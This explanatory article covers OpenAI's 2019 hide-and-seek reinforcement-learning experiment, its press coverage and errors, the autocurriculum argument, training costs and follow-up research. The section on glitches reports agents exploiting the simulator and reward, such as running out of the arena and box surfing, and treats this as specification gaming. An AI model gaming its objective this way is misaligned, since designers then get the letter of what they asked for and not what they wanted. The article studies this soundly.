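# How OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment was received and what it influenced

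## The 2019 experiment and its coverage in the press

On 17 September 2019 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, released a paper, a blog post, a video and the code for an experiment in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. Each agent was a program that steered a small body through a virtual arena. Bowen Baker and six co-authors rewarded the agents almost solely for staying out of sight or for finding the other side. Over several hundred million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to get in over ramps and eventually to ride on top of the boxes. The researchers argued that competition between agents in a rich enough world might keep producing new and more complex behaviour with no fixed end point.

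### The rules of the game

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. At first, the agent's actions are close to random. When a sequence of actions earns more reward than usual, the training algorithm makes those actions slightly more likely.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) set their game in a physics simulator. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed fixed walls, three to nine boxes that either team could move, and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects in front of them, and lock objects in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each agent could see other agents and objects only if they were in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it.

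Each episode of the game lasted 240 time steps. The first 96 were a preparation phase in which nobody scored and the seekers could not move, giving the hiders time to run away or move objects. After that, each team scored as a unit. Every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the reverse. An agent that left an 18-metre square took a penalty of 10. There were no other rewards or penalties, so agents earned nothing for pushing a box or climbing a ramp.

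The agents learned to use boxes because their opponents kept improving. OpenAI trained them through self-play, in which agents compete against copies or versions of themselves, so that opponents improve as they do. In the reported runs, a single neural network controlled all the agents, both hiders and seekers. Against a clumsy seeker, a hider does well enough by running away. Once the seekers chase competently, running away no longer works as well, and a hider that happens to end up behind a box scores better than one that doesn't. The seekers' progress has given the hiders a new task. A sequence of new tasks that competing agents create for each other by changing their behaviour is called an autocurriculum. According to Synced's *Why Playing Hide-and-Seek Could Lead AI to Humanlike Intelligence*, the word was only months old at the time and came from DeepMind, the London laboratory.

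### Six stages

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to use the preparation phase to build shelters, pushing boxes together or against a wall and locking them in place. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp up to the shelter and jump in over the top. Some 10 million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before they started to build.

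After roughly 110 million games, Baker and colleagues believed that the game had nothing more to offer, because the seekers had apparently lost their only tool when the ramps were locked. But the seekers could still climb a locked ramp. After 380 million games in total, they had learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step across onto the box, and travel on it to the hiders' shelter. Baker and colleagues named this box surfing. It works because agents in the simulator move by applying a force to themselves, and can do so even when they aren't touching the ground. If an agent is also gripping the box beneath it, the box moves with it.

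The hiders eventually responded to surfing by locking every loose box before they built anything. The paper's text gives no episode count for this last stage, surf defence, but Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts it at 458 million games. Doyle (2019), in *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way*, puts surfing at 388 million games and the defence 70 million games later, the same total.

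Quanta Magazine reports that the team more or less expected the first four stages. They had put ramps and movable boxes into an arena full of walls, so they had presumably thought about climbing. The last two stages surprised them. Surfing was the more surprising of the two, since the hiders' locking of the boxes repeated what they had already done with the ramps.

The figure of six stages comes from one kind of arena. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls, they found four stages with teams of varying size and only two with one hider against one seeker. In some of those two-stage runs, the hiders never built a shelter and instead ran around using a box as a shield.

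### From the release to the reposts

In *Hide_and_seek*, a short note on his personal site, Baker (2019) listed "cool press coverage" from the Financial Times, Vox, MIT Technology Review, TechCrunch, IEEE Spectrum, New Scientist, VentureBeat and Synced. The coverage was broad for a reinforcement learning paper.

By the next day the story had reached the programmers' forum Slashdot, under the headline *AI Learned To Use Tools After Nearly 500 Million Games*. One reader thought of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Another wrote that 500 million iterations "sounds more like brute-force search, than intelligent behavior". Someone replied, correctly, that a system that keeps improving over those iterations is not doing brute-force search, and someone else told the doubter to watch the video.

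In October, KDnuggets published *OpenAI Tried to Train AI Agents to Play Hide-And-Seek* (2019), whose full headline described the researchers as "shocked" by what the agents learned. Two Minute Papers, a YouTube channel that explains research papers, made a video about the experiment, which Upcarta lists as *OpenAI Plays Hide and Seek…and Breaks The Game!* The following May, Net Literacy's *OpenAI plays hide and seek and breaks the game* (2020) recommended the video as "magnificent and weird". The paper itself, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2020), appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences. Hackaday, a site for hardware hobbyists, later wrote that OpenAI had "recently" observed exciting behaviour in a hide-and-seek game. Its readers pointed out that the news was from September 2019, and one complained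 about two-year-old articles being presented as new.

### What the reports stressed

Nearly all the reports led with tool use, which was reasonable since it is in the paper's title. Many also compared the game to evolution, as the paper itself does. Baker and colleagues open with the arms races of natural selection, in which one organism's new strategy changes the problem its neighbours have to solve, and they present self-play as a way to create the same pressure in a computer.

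The paper discusses flaws in the simulator in only one paragraph near the end, but headlines emphasized them. Two Minute Papers described the agents as breaking the game, and Engadget described them as cheating in *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*. OpenAI had already encouraged this emphasis in its Twitter announcement, reproduced by The Sociable, which described agents "ultimately using tools in the environment to break our simulated physics". Someone who learned of the work from that sentence would take the glitches for the main finding.

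Some details changed as the story was retold. OpenAI had written in its blog post that the agents found strategies "some of which we did not know our environment supported". Packt Hub, a publisher's technology news site, wrote that some strategies "were not even supported by the training environment", which implies that the agents did something impossible in the simulator. The simulator did support box surfing, but the designers had not noticed.

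Engadget treated OpenAI's intervals between stages as running totals. It reported that ramp use began at 75 million games and ramp defence at 85 million, but the correct totals are 100 and 110 million. It also applied those figures to the wrong environment. It described hiders dragging the ramp into their room and then blocking the doors, which happened in a simpler environment that OpenAI built for illustration, where agents could not lock ramps.

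VentureBeat followed the paper more closely than most outlets and covered the tests of whether the agents' skills carried over to new tasks. Yet it reported that the researchers had pursued "undirected exploration", the paper's term for the rival methods they argue against. It also credited them with suggesting that such work might support systems that diagnose illnesses and segment CT scans, though the main text of the paper contains nothing about medicine.

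### Four thousand games, and an unbeatable strategy

Two errors deserve a closer look, because each changes what a reader would conclude from the experiment.

Benson covered the work for the magazine Inverse in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools*. The article correctly reports that there were nearly 500 million games. Baker told Benson that they took five days, with around 4,000 running in parallel. The subheading, "It only took 4,000 games over five days," wrongly gives the number of games running at once as the total.

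The true figures are roughly consistent. Running 500 million games in 4,000 parallel slots means 125,000 games per slot. Over five days, that leaves about three and a half seconds per game, which is plausible for a simulator. The subheading's figure of 4,000 games is too low by a factor of 125,000. The hiders needed about 25 million games to learn to build a shelter, so 4,000 games would have produced no results worth reporting. Inverse corrected the article's identification of Baker and its account of how OpenAI is governed on 23 September, but left the subheading unchanged.

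It is an unlucky number to get wrong. Baker and colleagues concede that their agents need "an enormous amount of experience", and a reader of the subheading would come away believing the opposite. (The impression of speed was not confined to Inverse. Danny Lange, then head of AI at the games company Unity Technologies, marvelled to Quanta Magazine that the systems had worked out "so quickly" how to use tools.)

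The other error is in *Ready or Not*, an item in The Batch, the newsletter of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI. It describes the hiders' last move, surf defence, in which they lock every spare object and then shut themselves in, as "the final, unbeatable strategy". "Final" is fair, because Baker and colleagues expected no seventh stage in this environment. But "unbeatable" is wrong, because they report in a footnote that the hiders' reward kept falling even after surf defence appeared. They think this is probably because the hiders have only 96 steps to lock up to nine boxes and two ramps and build a shelter, and a team of one or two often cannot finish. In the preparation phase, teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

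The claim holds for the paper's example games, where the seekers do not get in once the hiders have locked everything and closed the shelter. But the agents were playing with random team sizes and random numbers of boxes, and across all those games the seekers' results were still improving. According to the same footnote, a team can also discover a new skill without its score going up, so the six stages do not necessarily correspond to rising scores.

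### What Baker told the journalists

Baker gave many interviews, and his tone in them can vary sharply. He told Synced that the team was excited because it saw dynamics similar to those of evolution on Earth, which had eventually produced humans, "kind of the AGI of the natural world". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do the full range of tasks that people can, and OpenAI's stated aim is to build one.) He added that if such a process could scale up to a much more complex environment, the agents might become able to "solve real tasks for us". He told Benson that agents in a world more like our own could perhaps "solve problems we don't yet have solutions for".

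He was more matter-of-fact with Quanta Magazine. "We aren't doing evolution in this environment," he said, though he did see analogous patterns. He described the agents as "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". His co-author Igor Mordatch said the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike, but it was unclear whether they organised their knowledge the way humans do.

These statements do not contradict each other. The cautious ones are about the agents that existed in 2019, and the hopeful ones all depend on the process scaling or on somebody building a richer world. The coverage rarely framed them as conditional. Synced put "Humanlike Intelligence" in its headline, and Benson wrote that the bots were learning "much in the way humans learn". Nothing in the experiment supports Benson's claim, and a child does not need 25 million games to think of hiding behind a box.

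Baker's caution about comparing the experiment to evolution seems justified, though he returned to the comparison himself when he told Quanta Magazine that a team which learns a skill is like an organism with a beneficial mutation. The comparison fits the pressure that each side puts on the other, but not the mechanism, because nothing in the experiment reproduced or died. An algorithm adjusted the numbers inside one network, which played both sides.

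Not every expert the press consulted was impressed. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods here" and asked whether the result should surprise anyone after Dota and StarCraft, two video games in which agents trained partly by self-play had already beaten professionals. His criticism of the methods is fair, since "Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" describes its algorithms as standard and presents the agents' behaviour as the new result.

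### The glitches, and their second career

The blog post from OpenAI has a section on "surprising behaviours", with the remark that agents quite often find a way to exploit the environment or the physics engine "in an unintended way". Box surfing is one of its examples. Another is endless running: before the team added a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders would occasionally pick up a box and simply keep going, out of the arena and away. Hiders also found that they could get rid of a ramp for good. Yi Wu and Baker explained to Synced that if a hider pushed a ramp against the walls at a corner, the ramp would pass through and disappear. The seekers had a ramp trick of their own, which was to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves into the air. (Doyle turned this into "at a right angle", which is a different manoeuvre.)

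Wu told Synced that the team found such things by watching the agents play. "Before it happens, you never know," he said. When they saw something weird, they tried to fix the physics.

Some of the coverage presented the glitches as a safety problem. Doyle relays a post in IEEE Spectrum that compared them with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that runs a paper-clip factory and comes to regard people as a source of useful atoms. In the same post, Baker agreed that such unexpected behaviour could be a safety problem in more complex environments. He also saw a "hopeful takeaway" in it, that such systems might find solutions people would not imagine.

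Safety researchers already used the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without bringing about what the designers wanted. Krakovna (2018) had started a public list of cases in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, and hide-and-seek was later added to it. The entry in a copy of the spreadsheet, nicholasjohnson.ch's *Specification Gaming Examples*, names Baker and colleagues, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of all four exploits, and credits an earlier collection by the writer Gwern Branwen, so at least two such collections included the example.

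How well the description fits depends on the exploit. Endless running fits clearly, because the designers wanted the hiders to hide, but the reward was for being out of sight, and the hiders earned it by leaving the play area. Box surfing is less clear. The designers wanted the seekers to get the hiders in view, and the surfing seekers did that by exploiting the physics rather than the scoring.

Baker and colleagues never quite settle whether box surfing was a legitimate strategy or a flaw. They present it in their main figure as the fifth stage, evidence that competition keeps generating new strategies, but their closing discussion lists it with hiders running away among the "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should rule out. The team penalised running away and tried to stop ramps from vanishing, but it left box surfing in. If it had removed surfing too, the hiders would have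 had no surfing to defend against, and the progression would, as far as anyone knows, have ended with ramp defence, where the team had expected it to end.

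## The case that competition drives open-ended complexity, and who took it up

Baker and colleagues presented the six stages as evidence for the argument that competition can supply an agent's tasks. An agent that practises a fixed task stops learning once it has solved it. Competing agents keep changing the task for each other, so they might go on learning without anyone having to invent new tasks. The argument is older than the experiment, and its fullest statement is more cautious than much of what people later said about hide-and-seek.

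### Go for one player

That statement appeared in March 2019, six months before the experiment. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a manifesto by four DeepMind researchers, begins with a solitary version of the board game Go. One player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board. Once the player has found that out by trial and error, there is nothing more to learn. If a second player now places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The board and the aim are the same, so all the added difficulty comes from the opponent.

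In their manifesto, Leibo and colleagues complain that most AI research was stuck on training agents alone. Researchers had trained agents to find their way through mazes, to forage, and to pass tests borrowed from psychology laboratories, but each agent could become only as clever as its environment required. To get a cleverer agent, somebody had to build another environment, which is about as much work as designing a video game. Leibo and colleagues call this "the problem problem". Baker and colleagues open their paper with the same worry. They say that specifying rewards for each task is slow and costly, and that an agent that has solved its task has little room left to improve.

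Competition is supposed to drive complexity because each side's improvement gives the other a new task. Let *u(h, s)* be the hiders' average score when the hiders follow policy *h* (a rule for choosing actions) and the seekers follow policy *s*. Leaving aside the penalty for leaving the arena, the seekers' score is −*u(h, s)*. While *s* stays the same, the hiders' task is to find the *h* that maximises *u(h, s)*, and they can't improve beyond that maximum. When the seekers switch to a better policy *s′*, the hiders' old policy may score much lower, and their task becomes maximising *u(h, s′)*. Their new policy, *h′*, then gives the seekers a new task.

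Leibo and colleagues call each of these changes a challenge, which they define as a change in the value of one policy relative to others. They call the learning that follows "exploration by exploitation". In the usual account of reinforcement learning, an agent must divide its time between exploiting the best behaviour it knows and exploring behaviour that might be better. Here the agent can explore just by pursuing reward, because its best behaviour keeps losing value. Before the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over walls, a hider gained nothing by dragging a ramp away. Afterwards the same action earned reward, so hiders could learn it without a separate incentive to explore.

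The hiders also had to learn on two levels, a point the manifesto stresses. They had to settle on a strategy, such as keeping the ramps from the seekers, and learn to carry it out through a sequence of basic actions: walk to the ramp, grip it, drag it, lock it. An agent with no reason to be near a ramp is very unlikely to complete such a long sequence by chance. The hope is that competition breaks the sequence into shorter steps, each of which is rewarded when the agent reaches it.

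### What could stop it

The notation does not guarantee that the next task will be new. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so two learners can cycle through the same three strategies forever. Leibo and colleagues give this example and add that agents can also fall into such cycles by forgetting, because an old strategy can return if a new generation no longer remembers how to beat it. In a game with few strategies, they expect the players to approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone and so no new tasks arise.

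Their evidence that the process can go on for a long time comes from board games. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by self-play, rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences human players had worked out, and later dropped some of them for variations of its own. But Go has an enormous number of possible strategies, and the manifesto doesn't assume that other settings have as many. They answer "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula will produce enough variety to solve the problem problem. They suggest that humans escaped the circles because cultural memory lets one innovation build on another, whereas other animals also have autocurricula but did not accumulate innovations in the same way.

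By that standard, hide-and-seek did fairly well while the progression lasted. The hiders who locked the boxes against surfing still tried to lock the ramps and build a shelter, all in the same 96 steps. They added each defence to the last instead of cycling between them.

The experiment tested only part of the theory. About half of the manifesto concerns cooperation, where the challenges come from inside a group. For example, a village that shares a pasture needs rules against overgrazing, then someone to enforce them, then a way to make people share the cost of enforcement, and each solution creates the next problem. Hide-and-seek teams scored as a unit, so the agents had to coordinate but never had to resolve a conflict of interest within their team.

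### Sims's creatures and other ancestors

The idea of an arms race came from biology. Both papers cite Richard Dawkins and John Krebs's 1979 article on arms races between and within species. Leibo and colleagues add the much older example of early photosynthesisers, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and so changed the conditions for everything that evolved afterwards.

In computing, Baker and colleagues trace their approach back to Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved creatures made of blocks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Sims set pairs of creatures to compete for a cube between them, and let the more successful ones reproduce. Their bodies evolved along with their behaviour, so creatures could respond to rivals by evolving different limbs. The hide-and-seek agents kept the same simple bodies and had to respond by using the objects around them. In more closely related work, published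 in 2018 by Trapit Bansal and colleagues, simulated figures learned to wrestle by self-play. Igor Mordatch co-wrote both that paper and the hide-and-seek one.

Baker and colleagues chose a simulated physical world because they wanted agents to learn skills that people would recognise and might one day use. Self-play had already produced elaborate behaviour in Go, Dota and StarCraft, but the skills learned in those games have little to do with physical tasks such as moving a box.

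### How strongly they put it

Baker and colleagues make their central claim in the paper's closing discussion. They write that the six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy suggest that self-play with simple rules in sufficiently complex environments "could lead to open-ended growth in complexity". They present this only as a possibility, and say in the same discussion that their own arena is not sufficiently complex.

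In one place, OpenAI's blog post is bolder than the paper about how well competition scales. According to the paper's abstract, competition "may scale better" than rival methods as environments become more complex. In the post, OpenAI writes that "we believe multi-agent competition will be a more scalable method" for producing skills relevant to humans. OpenAI is more tentative when it writes that agents adapting to each other "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior".

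The six rounds are good evidence that a rival can supply new tasks without a designer's help, which is the second step of the argument. They provide much less evidence about whether the new tasks would ever run out in a larger world. On that question, Baker and colleagues had only the general argument and the analogy with life on Earth.

### The comparison with intrinsic motivation

Intrinsic motivation had been proposed as another way to train agents without hand-made tasks. It rewards an agent for reaching new or surprising states instead of for success at a task, and it needs no opponent or game. Baker and colleagues tested it in the same simulator because the case for competition would have been much weaker if intrinsic motivation had also produced shelters and ramp-climbing.

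They used two versions of a reward for novelty. In count-based exploration, the agent counts its visits to each state and earns more for states it has rarely visited. The researcher has to decide what counts as a state. Random network distillation instead uses two neural networks. One has random settings that never change, and the other learns to predict the first one's output. The predictions are poor for unfamiliar observations and improve as those observations become familiar, so the prediction error can serve as the reward.

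To compare the results, Baker and colleagues measured how far the agents and boxes moved during an episode. They started everything in one quarter of the play area so that an agent looking for novelty would have somewhere new to go. Count-based exploration produced the most movement when the state consisted only of the boxes' positions on the floor. Movement fell when they added the boxes' rotation and velocity, and it was also low when they used everything the agents could observe, with one to three agents in the arena. The fall was especially large for the boxes. Random network distillation, a method designed for such rich observations, did slightly better than counting when the state included everything the agents could observe.

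The likely reason is that each quantity added to the state multiplies the number of possible states. Suppose the tally divides every quantity into ten bins. The position of one box on the floor then gives 10² = 100 possible states, and the agent can reach a new one only by moving the box. Adding the box's angle and two components of its velocity gives 10⁵ = 100,000. If the state also includes the agent's own position and the direction it faces, the agent can earn its novelty reward by wandering around without touching a box.

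Baker and colleagues conclude that count-based exploration works in a complex world only if someone picks out the interesting quantities by hand, and that self-play doesn't need this help. The first claim follows from their results, but the second is more doubtful, because people made choices for the hide-and-seek agents too. They chose a game about lines of sight and filled the arena with objects that block them and can be moved and locked. These choices gave the agents a hint about what mattered, though a less direct one than telling them to pay attention to the boxes.

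The measurement also has a weakness, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge when they call movement a proxy for meaningful interaction. The agent that moved the boxes most was the one rewarded for moving them. OpenAI describes such agents as moving objects around "in a seemingly undirected fashion". A hider that has reached the surf defence stage locks boxes in place, so ranked by movement alone, it could easily come out below an agent that pushes boxes around for no purpose.

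The case for hide-and-seek ultimately rests on watching what the agents do. OpenAI calls the comparison qualitative and the hide-and-seek behaviour "more human interpretable". Anyone who watches a hider close itself in will probably agree, though partly because they already know the game. A comparison with two methods in one arena is also weak evidence for a forecast about environments in general. Baker and colleagues sought a more quantitative answer through transfer tests, in which they gave trained agents new tasks.

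### The first verdicts

When Quanta Magazine asked other researchers about the work, Joel Leibo, the manifesto's first author, saw it as another robust example of the process he had described. He also wondered whether the history of life is "a self-play process that continually responds to its own previous innovations". The experiment gave his new term its best-known illustration, and OpenAI's post thanks him for feedback on the post and the paper, along with Jeff Clune, who is known for work on open-ended algorithms. Asking for such feedback is normal, but Leibo's approval adds little to the evidence because he was not a neutral judge.

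Danny Lange of Unity went further than Baker and colleagues, asking "Would they invent a ladder?" and seeing "nothing here that prevents" tool use from becoming more and more complex. But the agents had no way to join two objects, so no amount of competition in that arena would have produced a ladder. Lange's remark makes sense only as a prediction about a richer simulator.

Wojciech Jaśkowski criticised the experiment most directly, saying that nothing in it was surprising after Dota and StarCraft. He thought it "nice to know that this is possible" but was sceptical about its usefulness. OpenAI's own account supports him, since the team reused the training infrastructure and algorithms from OpenAI Five, its Dota system, and Dactyl, its robot hand. If self-play at scale could already find new strategies in a game as complicated as Dota, finding six in hide-and-seek was a smaller achievement.

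Mordatch, by then at Google Brain, replied that the setting made the difference. He said it was hard to imagine a Dota or Go agent "jumping out of the game and starting to solve real-world tasks". The hide-and-seek agents could develop further, and had taught themselves to make tools as well as to win.

Mordatch has a point about the reward. In most earlier studies of tool use, as Quanta notes, using the tool was the goal, whereas here the agents earned points only for hiding and finding. That was new, and Jaśkowski leaves it out of his comparison with Dota. But "make" overstates what the agents did. They arranged boxes into shelters, and the designers had supplied the boxes and the ramps. Mordatch's agents had not passed the test he applies to Dota either, since nobody had shown one solving a real task outside its game.

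Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether such work aims to copy the way evolution fits an animal to one niche, or to reproduce the ability of humans and other higher animals to deal with situations they have never met. According to the autocurriculum argument, agents will face a long series of new tasks, but that could lead to either result. An agent might become more and more specialised in beating one kind of opponent. Toussaint's question is harder to answer than Jaśkowski's, because it would remain open even if the agents invented a seventh or eighth stage.

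### At the conference and in the classroom

Other specialists thought well of the paper. The programme of the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations lists it in the Monday session of talks and spotlights on multi-agent systems. According to Paper Copilot, a site that collects conference statistics, the organisers accepted 687 of 2,594 submissions and chose 48 of the accepted papers for talks and 108 for spotlights. That puts the hide-and-seek paper in the top 6 per cent of submissions. The selection doesn't show whether the agents' behaviour or the larger claim about open-endedness impressed them.

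Teachers and students had picked up the work well before the conference, in three documents that share the title *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction*. Vitalab (2019) published a reading note the day after the release. Ortega and Rodríguez (2019) wrote a report that October for a university course in advanced AI techniques. Leroy (2020) prepared 41 lecture slides that show the video as a "teaser" before they explain what reinforcement learning is.

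All three took their title from OpenAI's blog post, which has "Interaction" where the paper's title has "Autocurricula", so most students first met the work under a title without the theoretical term. According to the Vitalab note, the learned strategies "transfer well to new problems", but OpenAI's post describes the transfer results as mixed.

### Later research

Two papers from autumn 2026 still cite the experiment, though one makes more use of it than the other. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) cites it alongside Bansal's work on simulated wrestlers and two well-known papers on learning skills without a task reward. Its title combines self-play with skill discovery, whereas Baker and colleagues had treated competition and unsupervised exploration as rival approaches. However, a citation alone is weak evidence of influence. Later papers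 have also drawn on the manifesto, including *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), which cites it and whose subtitle refers to "open-ended strategy innovation" using foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind today's chatbots.

*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from a group called MirroS, draws much more heavily on hide-and-seek, restaging the game with foundation models as the players. A game engine tracks where everything is, and a second network turns the engine's output into realistic video, which is all the agents see. After each round, the agents examine their failures and record what they learned in a "playbook", which the next round's agents inherit and revise. The agents began using ramps and building shelters within a handful of games.

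The new version keeps the game and some of its famous behaviours, but the explanation for them is different. The 2019 agents started without knowing what a ramp was for, and could learn this only through pressure from their opponents. The *AgentGarten* agents already have that knowledge from pretraining and have to learn how to apply it in a particular arena. Their quick success is therefore not evidence that competition creates new skills from nothing.

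Leibo and colleagues turned to competition because people had to build every new environment by hand. *AgentGarten* bears on that premise because it has a coding agent write the environment from a picture or a short text, inspect the result and repair it. MirroS expects such worlds to grow in number and difficulty along with the agents that practise in them. If that works, competition would no longer be the only source of tasks that doesn't depend on human labour. A person or program would still have to decide which new worlds are worth practising in, whereas in a competitive game the opponent does this by finding what the agent cannot yet handle.

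## What the result cost in training, and whether the cost has fallen

A rival may supply new tasks automatically, but an agent still has to play a great many games to learn from them. The Batch saw this as the main limit of the work, arguing in *Ready or Not* that the need to play 480 million rounds "limits such techniques to simulated environments". It hoped for methods that would let physical robots learn from thousands of games, before they wore out. If a round between real robots took one minute, 480 million rounds played one after another would take more than 900 years.

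Sample complexity is the amount of play an agent needs to learn a behaviour, counted in episodes or time steps. It is separate from the hours or hardware that training takes. A faster computer gets through the same games sooner, which helps a laboratory with a simulator but not a robot that has to learn in the real world. Only lower sample complexity would answer the objection in The Batch.

### The bill

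Baker and colleagues give detailed figures only up to ramp defence, the fourth of the six stages. Their standard network had 1.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. It needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion time steps, and 34 hours. The figures agree with each other, since 132.3 million episodes of 240 steps make 31.75 billion. Spread over the 122,400 seconds in 34 hours, that is about 259,000 time steps a second. (Their account of the stages puts ramp defence at about 110 million games. They don't explain the difference, but the lower figure may mark the first appearance of the behaviour and the higher one the point where hiders did it reliably.)

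Synced reported that the whole progression took three to four days on 16 GPUs and 4,000 CPUs. CPUs are ordinary processors, and GPUs are chips that do many similar calculations at once. The 458 million games up to surf defence would take 4.9 days at 259,000 steps a second, which is closer to the five days Baker mentioned to Inverse. Both reports could be right, because the speed depended on the run's settings.

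Ramp defence therefore emerged less than a third of the way through training. Later researchers who claim to have reduced the training that hide-and-seek requires mostly measure how much is needed to reach that stage. The behaviour that surprised OpenAI took about 300 million more games to appear.

### Why it took so much play

Baker and colleagues think the agents probably needed so much training because the rewards "are not directly aligned with the resulting behavior". A hider that locks a ramp away is rewarded only later, if a seeker that would have climbed in can't, and by then the hider has taken dozens of other actions that could also explain the reward. The algorithm can tell which actions helped only by averaging over many games.

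A test of batch size fits this explanation. The batch is the recorded play that the algorithm uses to calculate each adjustment to the network. OpenAI's standard batch was 64,000 chunks of ten consecutive time steps, or 640,000 steps. With half that batch, the agents took more hours to learn ramp defence but needed only slightly more games. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, they never learned it, so a laboratory with a quarter of OpenAI's equipment could not simply use a quarter of the batch and train for four times as long. A small batch probably contains too few successes for the algorithm to tell them from luck.

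The agents also had help that is easy to provide only in a simulator. During training, a second network called the critic estimates how the rest of the game will go, and the algorithm uses that estimate to evaluate the agent's actions. OpenAI gave the critic information about the whole arena, including what walls hid from the agent. When the critic received only what the agent could see, agents trained with the same computing budget never progressed beyond using ramps. The Batch imagined rescue robots that sift through rubble, but nobody will have a complete map of the rubble to use in training them.

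Small changes to the rules could also greatly change the amount of training needed. Baker and colleagues report that it rose drastically when each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team. In a variant where hiders guarded food, they learned to trap the seekers in a corner after about 70 billion samples of play. Removing a penalty for standing near the walls halved that figure, and applying the penalty throughout the game doubled it. The figure of 132.3 million episodes therefore applies to one carefully tuned game, and a designer who built a different one could not have predicted how much training it would need.

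### Faster computing

The most direct way to cut the cost of training is to run it on a more efficient system. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) did this in *SRL*, using OpenAI's environment, network and learning settings. Training involves three jobs: simulating the games, running the network to choose actions, and updating the network. Their system gives each job its own pool of machines and keeps the machines busy. For instance, a processor waiting for the next action in one game switches to another.

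With CPUs choosing the actions, the agents reached ramp defence up to three times faster than OpenAI's had, and with GPUs up to five times faster, which would cut 34 hours to about seven. They also needed fewer games in the GPU version. Mei and colleagues attribute this partly to fresher data, because in a large system some machines play with an outdated copy of the network and the algorithm learns less from those games.

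They credit the speed to their system's design, but the comparison cannot establish that, because they ran on A100 GPUs, which Nvidia released in 2020, and compared their times with OpenAI's published times for older hardware. They also write that the original authors never revealed how much computing the experiment had used. This is a little odd, because Synced printed a figure in 2019, in an article that quotes Yi Wu, who co-wrote both papers.

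Mei and colleagues then doubled the size of the map without lengthening the game, so hiders had more ground to cover in the same preparation time. On the same hardware, the agents took almost twice as long to reach ramp defence. Doubling the hardware to more than 15,000 CPU cores and 32 A100s halved that time in the CPU version but made little difference in the GPU version.

Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, presented Madrona, a game engine that runs thousands of copies of a world on one GPU. Their version of hide-and-seek, including the physics and the lines of sight, runs at more than 1.9 million steps a second, about seven times the rate of OpenAI's whole cluster. At that speed, simulating 31.7 billion steps would take 4.6 hours on a single GPU.

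This figure covers only simulation. Training also requires the agents' network to choose an action for every agent at every step and learn from the results. How much faster training becomes depends on the game. A post by the Madrona team describes a researcher whose training runs in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, fell from over an hour to under a minute. But *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) warns that complex branching rules slow GPU simulators down, because a GPU works best when it performs the same operation on many pieces of data at once.

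Researchers now usually respond to the large number of samples training needs by building faster simulators. Synced's *NYU & Stanford's GPUDrive* (2024) called the need for billions of steps "a major barrier" to using such methods outside games, and described a driving simulator, built on Madrona, that produces a million steps a second. Faster simulators make it easier to run billions of steps, but agents still need that many.

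### Better practice

In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023), Chen, Xu and colleagues, a Tsinghua University team that again included Wu, tried to directly reduce the number of samples that training needs. In ordinary self-play, every game starts from the beginning, so agents spend most of their time on situations they have already mastered or cannot yet handle. The team instead started many games in the middle, from positions where the agents had the most to learn.

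Chen and colleagues explain the benefit with a version of rock-paper-scissors. Two players play up to *n* rounds, and the first player earns a reward only by winning all of them, so the game ends at the first draw or loss. If both choose at random, the first player wins each round with probability 1/3 and the whole game with probability (1/3)ⁿ. For *n* = 10, a learner would need an average of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 games to see a reward. If the learner can instead start from any position it has already reached, it can practise the last round first, where a win earns the reward immediately. Once it has learned the value of that position, it can treat reaching the position as the reward for the previous round, and so on back to the start. The amount of play then grows in proportion to *n*, and by their bounds, ten rounds take fewer than 700 steps in total.

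Hide-and-seek has no such obvious order, so the algorithm has to find useful positions itself. It stores positions from earlier games and favours those where its estimate of the outcome is changing quickly or where its estimates differ from one another. It starts 70 per cent of games from stored positions and the rest in the normal way. While the hiders were learning to build, it mostly placed them inside the room, where blocking the door is easier. The seeker often started next to a wall while it was learning to use the ramp.

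The agents went through all four stages up to ramp defence with half the samples that ordinary self-play needed. But the game was much smaller than OpenAI's main one. It had two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp, lasted 80 steps, and let every agent see everything. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their method would also halve the samples needed in the full game. If it did, ramp defence would still take about 66 million episodes.

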